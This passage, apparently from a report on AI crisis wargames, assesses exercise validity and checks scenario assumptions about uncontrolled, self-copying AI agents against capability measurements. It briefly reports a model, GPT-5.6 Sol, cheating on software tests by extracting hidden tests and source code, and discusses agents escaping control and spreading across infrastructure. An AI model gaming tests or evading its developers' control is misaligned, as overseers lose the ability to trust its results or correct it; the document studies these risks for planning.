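Ambler and colleagues warn that skipping or merging stages may lead planners to derive requirements from incomplete concepts. They also warn against approving a solution before anyone understands the problem, and against choosing a technology because it is available. If planners discover a mistake during the fifth game, they can trace it back through the sequence to where it began.

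Robot Insurgency covers several of these stages in two hours. The players meet the problem, discover gaps and start to name capabilities, but they have no agreed concept for dealing with uncontrolled AI agents. To contain the agents, a government needs a way to isolate networks, while to negotiate, it needs a way to communicate with them and some understanding of their goals. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the communications network would prevent negotiation. The players wanted both a means of counterattack and a better understanding of the agents' motives, but an official who bought the weapons first would have unknowingly chosen a concept for dealing with the agents.

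RAND could use the second game in the sequence to choose between containment and negotiation before it compiles a longer list of capabilities. It would run the game separately for each concept, with the same briefing and government resources. The rules for how the agents react to an offer to negotiate would need particular care, since those rules could determine the result.

The full sequence has drawbacks for AI exercises because it is untested and was designed for force planning that takes years and looks 10 to 20 years ahead. A group that spent two years on the first four games might finish with precise requirements for defending against an AI system that companies had since replaced. Shorter games in the same order would keep most of the logic, provided the organisers updated the assumed AI system between games.

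### From a wish to a testable requirement

Asking users questions during a game can make a vague request more precise. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Technology Seminar War Games*, a guide to games that bring soldiers and technologists together, describes an officer who wants a sensor with a longer range. When someone asks whether range is all that matters, the officer adds that the sensor should also be harder to detect and need less technical support. A developer working from the first request might have built a powerful sensor that was easy to detect and kept breaking down.

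The same questioning can turn "we need faster attribution" into a requirement with a user, a function, a time limit and a measure. A test needs all four, because a team that answers quickly for an intelligence analyst may still be too slow for the President. The figures below are only examples:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User | The National Security Advisor, who presents response options to the President |
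| Function | State whether a government, a terrorist group or an uncontrolled AI agent carried out the attack, or say that the evidence is insufficient |
| Time limit | 24 hours after the first confirmed attack |
| Measure | The right answer in at least 18 of 20 staged attacks, with no false accusation against a government |

Engineers can stage the 20 attacks and keep their origin secret from the team. This test separates good teams from mediocre ones fairly well. A team that is right 70% of the time would get at least 18 right in only about 4% of such tests, while a team that is right 95% of the time would do so in 92%. The test is made stricter by a ban on false accusations because, as calculated earlier, accusing the wrong government could be worse than having no answer.

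The time limit should follow from what the user has to do next. Suppose responders need 24 hours to remove the AI agents and must finish before there are more than 1,000 copies. If there are 100 copies at the start and their number grows by a factor of 1.3 every six hours, it will reach 1,000 after about 53 hours. The team then has 29 hours to identify the agents. If the number grows by a factor of only 1.05 every six hours, reaching 1,000 will take almost 12 days, and the team has nearly 11 days. The government would then be soon enough if it took a week, as it did in Robot Insurgency, and the country might not need a new attribution team.

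The organisers should also ask what already exists. The Naval Postgraduate School notes that officers sometimes reject a new technology because they have something almost as good. More often they object that it would be hard to train people to use it, expensive to maintain or impossible to supply during a fight. An attribution team might face similar objections. It may depend on records that companies are slow to hand over, or on experts busy defending their employers' networks on the day of the attack.

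Teams can fail a requirement written this way, which makes it more useful to a government than an open-ended goal. If no team can pass the test within 24 hours, officials know they have to plan a response that doesn't depend on attribution. They might then spend the money on stronger defences and backup systems instead.

### Requirements that organisations have acted on

In an example from outside AI, the Marine Corps identified a requirement for a new operating concept, the Stand-in Force, after a series of wargames and workshops on the Indo-Pacific. Smith and colleagues offer the capabilities and playbooks in Robot Insurgency as areas for research and investment rather than as requirements.

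The US Army has come closer to acting on an AI exercise. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an event set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyberwar. An enemy uses AI to launch repeated attacks that adapt to the Army's defences, possibly faster than people can respond. Executives from 14 technology companies suggested responses and took questions from officers and officials. Although it was called a wargame, the event was closer to a seminar and did not simulate the conflict step by step.

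Afterwards the Army planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and have two cyberdefence units test them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, had written down 19 lessons, none of which was a product. He also asked his staff to work out how much risk the Army should accept from AI agents that act on their own, and whether that level might differ between peacetime and war.

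These were plans, and the exercise was not their only cause. The Army had already set aside money for rapid purchases, so it probably intended to buy something whatever the participants said. The suggestions came from technology executives, whose companies may profit if the Army decides it needs more AI. The trial in two units is therefore especially important, because it will test the tools with soldiers who didn't propose them and have no reason to sell them.

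## What an exercise can validly show without a real system

The two Army units due to test AI tools can find out whether the tools help today's cyberdefenders. Because an enemy's 2027 AI does not exist yet, they can't test whether it would adapt its attacks as quickly as the AI in the exercise.

### Six kinds of validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Researchers distinguish several kinds, and six of them matter for exercises on future AI:

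| Kind | Meaning | AI example | Does a check need the real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | People who know the subject find the exercise plausible | Security engineers read a briefing on self-spreading agents and find nothing absurd in it | No |
| Content | The exercise includes the important parts of the problem | An exercise on attacks on water supplies includes players who run water utilities | Partly, because the real system may cause problems that nobody thought of |
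| Construct | The exercise measures what the organisers claim it measures | Requests for an attribution team reflect a need for one, and not just a gap in the briefing | Only if the organisers claim to measure the AI's behaviour |
| Internal | A difference in results comes from the difference that the organisers introduced | Groups with a draft playbook agree sooner because they have the playbook | No |
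| External | The result holds for other people and for real crises | Real ministers who faced real agents would also disagree about who had attacked | Yes, wherever the result depends on how the AI behaves |
| Predictive | The result matches later events | When such an attack happens, governments do disagree in this way | Yes, and the crisis has to happen too |

Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to achieve and the least useful. A good novelist could write a briefing that sounds right to engineers, and engineers might reject an accurate description of an AI system two years away.

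An exercise's construct validity depends on what its organisers claim it measures. When an expert plays the AI, the exercise is a sound measure of how that expert expects an AI to behave, but nobody can say how well it represents the AI's actual behaviour until there is an AI to compare it with.

Organisers can already check some of an exercise's external validity without the assumed system, because some of it concerns people. If the players were analysts, organisers can repeat the exercise with serving officials to see whether the results hold. They can also compare the players' arguments with the arguments officials had during a real cyberattack.

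### The argument behind a requirement

Suppose that in one scenario an AI agent controls the pumps at 600 water utilities and somebody hijacks it. The players must decide whether to disconnect the agent. Nobody at the utilities can run the pumps by hand any more, so disconnecting it would leave cities without water. Afterwards the organisers recommend that the government train engineers in manual operation. Their argument has four premises:

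1. Given the hijacked agent and the utilities that depend on it, officials would have to decide whether to disconnect it.
2. The decision goes badly without engineers who can run the pumps by hand.
3. The agent, and the utilities' dependence on it, are credible.
4. Trained engineers could keep the water running.

How groups play an exercise is good evidence about which decisions people would face. If eight groups out of ten spend the session arguing about whether to disconnect the agent, that decision probably matters to anyone in the same situation. If most groups avoid that choice, for example by having the developer replace the agent with a clean copy, the organisers have found a flaw in their reasoning before anyone has spent money on training.

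Play can also give evidence about whether the decision goes badly without the engineers. This evidence is good when the players fail because of their own institutions. Two ministries might each believe that the other keeps the list of affected utilities, a confusion that also exists outside the scenario. The evidence is weaker when the failure comes from a ruling, because the adjudicator decided how many cities ran out of water.

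The players can't show that the agent or the utilities' dependence on it is credible, because the briefing supplied both. A survey of how many utilities let software control their pumps, and how many still employ people who could take over, would be much better evidence about the dependence.

Exercises rarely test whether a capability that players request would work. Robot Insurgency, for example, did not test the counterattacks its players wanted. A utility could test its engineers directly by switching off its control software for a day and having them run the pumps.

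An organiser can use rough probabilities to estimate how much this limits the conclusion. They might start with a 50% chance that the scenario is credible. If it is, there might be a 60% chance that officials face the decision, then a 50% chance that it goes badly without engineers, and a 60% chance that trained engineers would succeed. The argument has a 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9% chance of being sound. A perfect series of exercises could make the organiser certain that officials face the decision and that it goes badly without engineers, which would raise the figure to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. More runs could not raise it further, but a trial at a utility could. If the trial raised the engineers' estimated chance of success to 95%, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%.

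A 30% chance may be enough to justify the training, because it costs little compared with a city losing its water and would also help in an ordinary software failure. That chance would be a poor basis for spending billions on a measure that works only against hijacked agents.

### The International Crisis Wargame

Organisers can achieve internal validity by giving a capability to randomly chosen groups and withholding it from the rest. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) did this with 580 players in 115 teams. Its International Crisis Wargame is about cyberattacks on the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. This subject poses much the same problem as future AI, because the researchers had no large set of past cases to study and lacked the technical data, probably secret, to judge whether such an attack would succeed.

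Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State in a dispute with Other State, an equally strong nuclear power, over a territory called the Gray Region. Some teams had an exploit, a cyberweapon that could stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning Other State had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams had both or neither. In the first scenario Other State took over the Gray Region, and in the second it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces.

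Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players then answered surveys about their reasons. No opponent responded to their moves and nobody adjudicated, so Schneider and colleagues could compare the plans directly. This format makes the event closer to a tabletop exercise than its name suggests.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
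| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team with only the vulnerability used its nuclear weapons early, although many scholars had expected that a state which feared losing control of them would be tempted to. On these teams, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some teams with a vulnerability gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch, which worried the researchers because it could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

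Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference in nuclear use to the exploit. The exact percentages are less certain. Only 9% of games in the second scenario included nuclear use, which is about ten teams at most, so a few different decisions would have changed the figures noticeably.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in the exploit. However, the teams with the exploit had read that it offered "a high probability of success", so their confidence may only show that they believed the handout. The teams without an exploit are better evidence. In the second scenario, just over 30% of them included an attack on Other State's nuclear networks in their plans, although their handout ruled out any access to those networks.

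An organiser of an AI exercise should expect the same. Players who have read that their government has no AI system able to hunt down hostile agents may still plan to use one, because they believe such systems exist. If the exercise compares teams with and without a capability, and some teams without it behave as if they had it, the measured effect of the capability will probably be too small.

The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than any that is likely to exist, unless a country had a highly centralised network with few backups. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis. If even an extreme cyberweapon made no difference, the researchers could conclude that a weaker one wouldn't either. This reasoning supports their finding that the vulnerability did not lead to early nuclear use, because the vulnerability was also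 extreme. The exploit did make a difference, but a more realistic one might not, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it. Likewise, an AI exercise with an extremely capable agent is most informative if the players' decisions stay the same. If their decisions change, the organisers need to run it again with a weaker agent.

### SIGNAL

SIGNAL, an online wargame from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, uses fixed rules instead of discussion. Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete over five rounds for territory, resources and infrastructure. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In each round, players first signal what they might do and where, then carry out some of those actions. They can trade, negotiate and deceive one another by text.

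*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used 425 games to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as ones with a small explosive yield, make nuclear use more likely. Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in 209 games and both types in the other 216. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher in the games with tailored weapons, a difference well within the range of chance.

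Even with 425 games, this result leaves open the possibility that tailored weapons have an effect large enough to matter to a government. The standard error that Reddie and Goldblum report gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about a third in the odds to a rise of about 57%.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people using similar scenarios, and in the survey the tailored weapons had a large effect. The odds that respondents would recommend nuclear use at least tripled. The paper gives the coefficient as 1.136 in its text and 1.316 in its table. The table's figure corresponds to a rise from about 33% to about 64% in the share who recommended nuclear use.

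The two methods gave different answers to the same question. One possible reason is that survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each respondent's top recommendation, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They would have liked to check the new method against real events, but there are almost none for nuclear war. Researchers would have the same difficulty deciding which method to believe if a survey and a game about future AI gave different results.

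Nuclear use was also far more common in SIGNAL than in the International Crisis Wargame. Reddie and Goldblum's model implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the SIGNAL games without tailored weapons. In SIGNAL, individuals competed for points over several rounds, whereas the cabinets in the other game discussed a single plan at a time. SIGNAL players also knew which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. So if 70% of groups in an AI exercise launch a counterattack, the format may be the main reason. A difference between two sets of groups that played under the same rules is more trustworthy.

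Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, similarly defend the method by arguing that a comparison within the game can be internally valid even if players don't behave as they would in real life. They leave it to further experiments to test whether experts and non-experts decide differently. This is a good defence of what the experiment shows about the game, but a government that wants to buy a capability needs the effect to carry over to its own officials.

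*Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most of the recorded research games came from paid players. Volunteers often waited several minutes because three people were seldom on the website at once, and team members sometimes logged in to fill the empty places. Whetzel and colleagues advise researchers to calculate in advance how many games they need, since small effects require more.

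An AI exercise can need many groups to test whether a change helps. Suppose half of all groups agree on a response within an hour, and the organisers want to know whether a playbook raises that share to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 39 groups with the playbook and 39 without. At 13 people per group, that is roughly 1,000 players. To detect a rise to only 60%, they would need nearly 800 groups in total.

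Fixed rules make such numbers possible because no adjudicator has to attend. But players can choose only actions the designers thought of, so a game like SIGNAL is unlikely to uncover a need that nobody had considered. Organisers could hold a few open discussions to find out what people ask for, then test the most promising request in a larger, more restricted game.

### A gap between people and a simulation

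People and computers can also get very different results from the same scenario. In a Swiss simulation, the Blue side's win rate appeared to be about 40% when people played, but it was about 3% in simulated play and no more than 10% after tuning.

Showing that the people were overconfident would require a record of what they expected, because a win rate measures only what happened. Blue might have done better with human players because Red's players made mistakes that the simulated Red avoided, or because Blue needed a clever plan that people could find and the simulated Blue could not. The change from 3% to as much as 10% also suggests that the simulation's result depended heavily on its settings.

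Chance could explain part of the gap if there were few human games. For example, if Blue won two of five games, its observed win rate would be 40%. But if Blue's true chance of winning each game were 10%, it would still win at least two of five about 8% of the time.

Organisers could separate these explanations by having people play Blue against the simulated Red. If Blue still won about 40% of its games, the simulated Blue was probably too weak. If it won only 10%, the human Red players were probably too weak. Asking Blue's players to estimate their chances before each game would measure their overconfidence directly.

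The people and the software both played under assumptions about how the weapons perform, so neither figure measures real combat. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using data from experimental wargames to validate computer models of conflict. That can reveal errors in how a model represents human choices, but if the game and the model share a false assumption about AI, their results would match and still be wrong.

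### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, many more than most organisers run. But the three senior facilitators, whose rulings influenced how the games ended, also co-wrote the paper, so they helped decide which patterns to report.

Only 17 of the 43 games have documentation forms, so a theme that appeared on every form could have occurred in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the games. The range would be narrower if the 17 were a random selection, but facilitators may have been more likely to complete a form after an eventful game, or less likely because they were tired.

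The study is better evidence that something can happen in the game than of how often it does. If players reached an agreement that collapsed because nobody could verify it, a government can learn from how it collapsed, however often that happened. Facilitators who have watched dozens of groups will also notice things that no form covers. The study gives weaker support to the claim that good futures almost always require coordination, because that claim is about frequency.

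Future organisers could record every game, if only on a single page, and have two outsiders classify the events without knowing what the designers expect. That would remove much of the designers' influence on the analysis, but not on the rulings.

### How much four runs can show

Four runs of an exercise can't establish that almost any group of players would make a particular request, even if all four groups make it, as happened for several capabilities in Robot Insurgency. Let *p* be the share of all possible groups that would make the request. The chance that four independent groups all make it is *p*⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 47%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is therefore about 47%, so four out of four is compatible with a request that only about half of all groups would make.

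| Result | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 3 of 4 runs | 25% |
| 4 of 4 runs | 47% |
| 10 of 10 runs | 74% |
| 59 of 59 runs | 95% |

If nobody mentions a particular need in four runs, as many as 53% of groups might still raise it.

These bounds assume that the groups are independent and that the organisers drew them at random from the population they want to learn about. In practice, organisers invite people they know, and those people often read the same reports. A facilitator who has heard a good idea in one run may also steer the next group towards it. Ten runs with such groups may give little more information than three or four independent runs.

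The bounds also apply only to groups that play the same scenario. If players asked for attribution in all of a thousand runs of Robot Insurgency, the lower bound would rise to 99.7%, but this would not show how often real attackers would be unknown. Organisers can learn the effect of a shared assumption only by changing it or checking it against outside evidence.

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, criticises a large military organisation for giving more weight to a result the more often it appeared in different wargames. Rubel points out that organisers tend to invite the same senior experts, so if one of them has a favourite idea, it will come up in game after game and look like a repeated finding.

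He also describes two imaginary games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires carefully work out whether the ships' defences would hold. In the other, they sink the ships on purpose to see how commanders handle the reports. Adding the losses together would treat sinkings the umpires invented as evidence that the ships are vulnerable. An analyst who counted power failures across AI exercises could easily make the same mistake, since some of the failures would be scripted.

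Rubel would rather combine different findings than count similar ones. One game might reveal that two ministries both expect to lead the response, and another that the government has no current contacts at the main cloud companies. Together, these findings give a fuller picture of the problem, even though each came from only one game.

### Critics and defenders

Rubel defends wargames but accepts that they produce insights rather than proofs. He calls the knowledge they produce "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but that people need judgement to apply it. An exercise therefore can't prove, for example, that racing to build advanced AI leads to disaster, but it can produce a scenario in which that happens, which people can then check for weak steps.

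According to Rubel, an event whose only data are the participants' remarks isn't a wargame and deserves less weight. Robot Insurgency would be such an event. His objection is serious if the organisers claim to know how a crisis would end, but much weaker if they only want to learn what information officials would look for, because the officials' remarks are then the evidence they need. Even then, people may ask for information in a discussion that they would ignore under real pressure.

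Players also take risks they would avoid in real life. Rubel explains that nobody will die, no local commander protests at a dangerous order, and nobody has to live with the consequences after the last move. In an AI exercise, a group might shut down the country's data centres with little hesitation. An organiser could have someone represent the hospitals and banks that depend on those centres, so that the group at least hears the objections.

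An unrealistic part of the setting can make a capability look better than it is. In 2000 the Naval War College's annual Global War Game examined whether computer networks would help commanders act faster. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to make quick, aggressive decisions. The commanders were able to strike first and won decisively, and the conclusion afterwards was that speed was very valuable. Rubel, who observed the game, rejects that conclusion because the leadership was so unrealistic. An AI defence that acts within seconds would look equally impressive in an exercise where the cabinet approved everything immediately.

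Schneider and colleagues value games partly because players become absorbed in them, which may make the players' behaviour closer to what it would be in a real crisis. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that participants came to see a game as real, or as something that could be real. Critics see a danger in this absorption, because it can persuade officials that a scenario is likely without giving them new evidence for it. Organisers could measure this effect by asking players before and after the session how likely they think the scenario is. A rise from 10% to 30% would mostly reflect how persuasive the exercise was.

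Sponsors create another problem, since they pay for an exercise and often have a stake in its result. A report by a working group of experienced wargamers, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, treats a game that appears valid but misleads its sponsor as the true opposite of a good one. The report adopts three warning signs from research on scientific fraud:

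- The people responsible think they already know the answer.
- Their careers are under pressure.
- They work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual result exactly.

Organisers of AI exercises could easily meet all three conditions without being dishonest. Many have firm views about the dangers of AI, depend on grants or contracts, and run events that no one could repeat exactly. Rubel adds that contractors who hope for more work have an incentive to avoid unwelcome findings.

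Defenders of these exercises are most convincing when an exercise exposes a gap in something that already exists. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal disaster help formally, when it had expected the help to come automatically. The requirement existed whether or not the game's disaster was realistic, and the agency could confirm it with a phone call. An AI exercise might similarly reveal that no official has the power to close a data centre, which a lawyer could check without knowing anything about future AI.

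Exercises can also be good evidence of how people make decisions, because the players really do reason and disagree. Rubel makes this argument about military command. The battle in a wargame is simulated, but officers who use their actual procedures and communications really do pass reports and orders, and researchers can study this as they would an experiment. Similarly, if officials in an AI exercise used their own crisis procedures and took 90 minutes to find out who was in charge, the delay would be real.

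### Frameworks for assessing an exercise

Downes-Martin and colleagues used a working definition of a valid wargame with four conditions: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, the participants play the game as designed, the analysis and report are honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. They called these conditions necessary but insufficient. An exercise about an AI system that could never exist might meet all four, because none requires the scenario to be true.

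Lakkaraju and colleagues set different criteria for experimental wargames. Other people must be able to repeat the game, and the researchers must control what varies, record it easily and stay out of the play. The game must also be realistic enough for the research question. Only the realism criterion concerns the scenario, so an organiser could meet the others with any assumed system, however far-fetched. That criterion leaves open how to judge the realism of a future AI.

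The British and Australian defence research agencies, Dstl and DSTO, have produced assessment frameworks, but wargamers have not settled on a common one. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* (2023), a review of the published research, describes a field with few published results and no universal method of analysis. This makes it hard to reproduce results or judge how well wargaming works.

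Without a shared standard, outside review is probably the most useful safeguard. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent board with the power to examine every stage of an exercise, including the assumptions and the data on capabilities. They also recommend that sponsors play the opposing side and not adjudicate. A sponsor who had to attack a proposed AI defence might find its weaknesses sooner than one who defended it.

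They also advise designers to fit a game to the sponsor's preconceptions as far as possible, so that the sponsor will accept the result, without letting those preconceptions drive the design or the analysis. This is riskier in games about AI. A sponsor's preconceptions about existing ships have been tested at least somewhat by experience with real ships, but a sponsor's idea of what AI will do in two years may be little more than a guess. Building the scenario around that idea would make the exercise more acceptable to the sponsor and possibly less accurate. The review board should therefore include people who test current AI models and have no stake in the sponsor's plans, and it should see the capability assumptions before the first run.

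## Checking assumed capabilities against measurements and forecasts

A review board cannot inspect the assumed system, but it can look at how well today's models perform and how quickly they are improving. The check takes four steps:

1. Rewrite the assumption as a claim that somebody could measure.
2. Find the nearest current measurement.
3. Extrapolate that measurement to the scenario's date.
4. State the gap that remains between the result and the assumption.

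The assumption that "AI agents can carry out complex operations without human direction" is too vague to be proven wrong. A board could check a version that gives a date, a kind of task, a success rate and a measure of difficulty, such as "by August 2027, an AI agent will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month."

In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, set out to assess two claims: that using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR also named things it would not assess, such as the model's alignment. Organisers of an exercise need to separate their claims in the same way. An agent that does excellent research might never try to escape its developer's control, so a scenario that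 assumes both needs evidence for each.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

For long tasks that an agent does alone, the nearest measurement is usually METR's time horizon, explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To set the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and reads the horizon off a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

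Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will be 12 × 2^(*n*/*d*) hours after *n* months.

Estimates of the doubling time differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

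Eighteen months after February 2026, these rates give horizons of roughly 70, 270 and 860 hours, or under two weeks, almost seven weeks and about five months of full-time work. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so the claim about month-long tasks holds at the two faster rates but not at the slowest.

Recent measurements fit the faster rates better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. For doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days, an organiser extrapolating from it for a year would have predicted horizons of 3.3, 8 and 17 hours respectively. Opus 4.6, a year later, had a horizon of 12 hours.

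But that figure is itself very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from both ends of the interval as well as the central estimate gives these horizons for August 2027:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
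| 7 months | 30 hours | 70 hours | 390 hours |
| 4 months | 110 hours | 270 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 89 days | 360 hours | 860 hours | 4,700 hours |

The figures range from less than a week's work to more than two years' work. Uncertainty about the starting point contributes slightly more to this range than the choice of doubling time, so measuring today's models better would help as much as a better theory of progress.

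The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's older task set and 89 days on the new one. Over 18 months, the shorter doubling time raises the forecast from about 390 hours to about 860. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

Equal multiples of the horizon also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch during 2024, so a doubling time that includes that year may be too short for later progress. However, the growth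 from one hour to 12 hours lies above the easy stretch, and it works out at a doubling about every 3.3 months. An organiser who must choose one rate could reasonably use a doubling time of four months.

Any forecast that assumes a fixed rate could be wrong if AI speeds up its own development. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's score on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through the 18 months, the horizon would reach about 1,290 hours instead of 270.

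Whether the acceleration will last depends on its cause. METR attributed most of it to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Progress that depends on spending slows when spending slows, but AI could continue to speed up its own development.

### Beyond the range of the tests

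METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set used for these figures. All three central forecasts for August 2027 are well above that limit. Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon only if the set includes some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and the best models had begun to solve nearly all of them.

Two newer results show the problem. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The same article gives a range for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the model's cheating. In some runs, Sol exploited the test environment to learn about hidden tests or extract source code that detailed the answer (METR, 2026). METR considered none of the figures in this range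 a reliable measure of what the model could do.

METR released a new set of evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence on how far AI can accelerate AI research. The set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An organiser can therefore extrapolate more confidently for an agent that writes and debugs software than for one that must choose a strategy whose quality nobody can quickly check.

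### From test tasks to real work

An agent that fails half the time may be useless to its owner, so many scenarios implicitly assume a higher success rate. Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's original figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Mythos Preview, the 80% figure is about four hours.

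A model with a 50% success rate can have very different chances on different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents with the same weaknesses would fail on the same tasks.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, with clearer success criteria and less need for knowledge of a particular organisation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that, because of differences like these, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten people. He quotes METR's own list of differences: software scores every task automatically, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

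Data from AI companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably around two hours, whereas models had scored 16 hours or more on METR's tasks months earlier. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

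The gap looks wider at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates real-work horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam concludes that the popular charts mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

The argument about the level is convincing, and another employer's test supports it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The argument about growth is weaker. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so their horizon at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months.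 Naam's claim of much slower growth is about the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is so short that agents could improve a lot at long tasks without changing it much.

A scenario about agents working inside a company should therefore start from the company data. If the organisers start from METR's figure instead, they should say how much they reduced it to account for the messiness of real work.

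### Agents that spread across infrastructure

A measurable version of the main assumption in Robot Insurgency might be that, within 18 months, agents will be able to break into computers, copy themselves, keep running for a week while defenders try to remove them, and control industrial equipment in several countries, all without human help.

A long time horizon matters less to this claim than it seems to. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task. Similarly, an agent that can break into one network in six hours can repeat the attack elsewhere, and its copies can work at the same time. It needs a longer horizon when the defenders change something and it has to find a new approach. The organisers should therefore ask for separate measurements of how reliably an agent completes a single attack and how well it adapts over several days.

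The UK AI Security Institute has tested parts of this ability in controlled settings and found that models can do simplified versions of some tasks an agent would have to complete to copy itself. It cautions that success in these tests does not mean an agent would succeed in real conditions. AI agents have since broken into a real company, Hugging Face, so the board need not treat unauthorised entry as speculation, but surviving for a week against defenders around the world is a much larger claim.

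One reason for the Institute's caution is that real defenders respond. Suppose each attempt to enter a network has a 30% chance of success. In a test without penalties, an agent that can keep trying will almost certainly get in. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the agent out, its chance of getting in falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. If defenders notice only 10% of failures, the chance is 81%. The component test measures only the 30%, but the outcome also depends on how often defenders notice failures.

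The remaining gap is in scale, persistence and control of physical machinery. An organiser could honestly present an intrusion into several companies as an extension of what agents have done, but a takeover of factories worldwide needs further assumptions, which the briefing should list.

### AI help with biological threats

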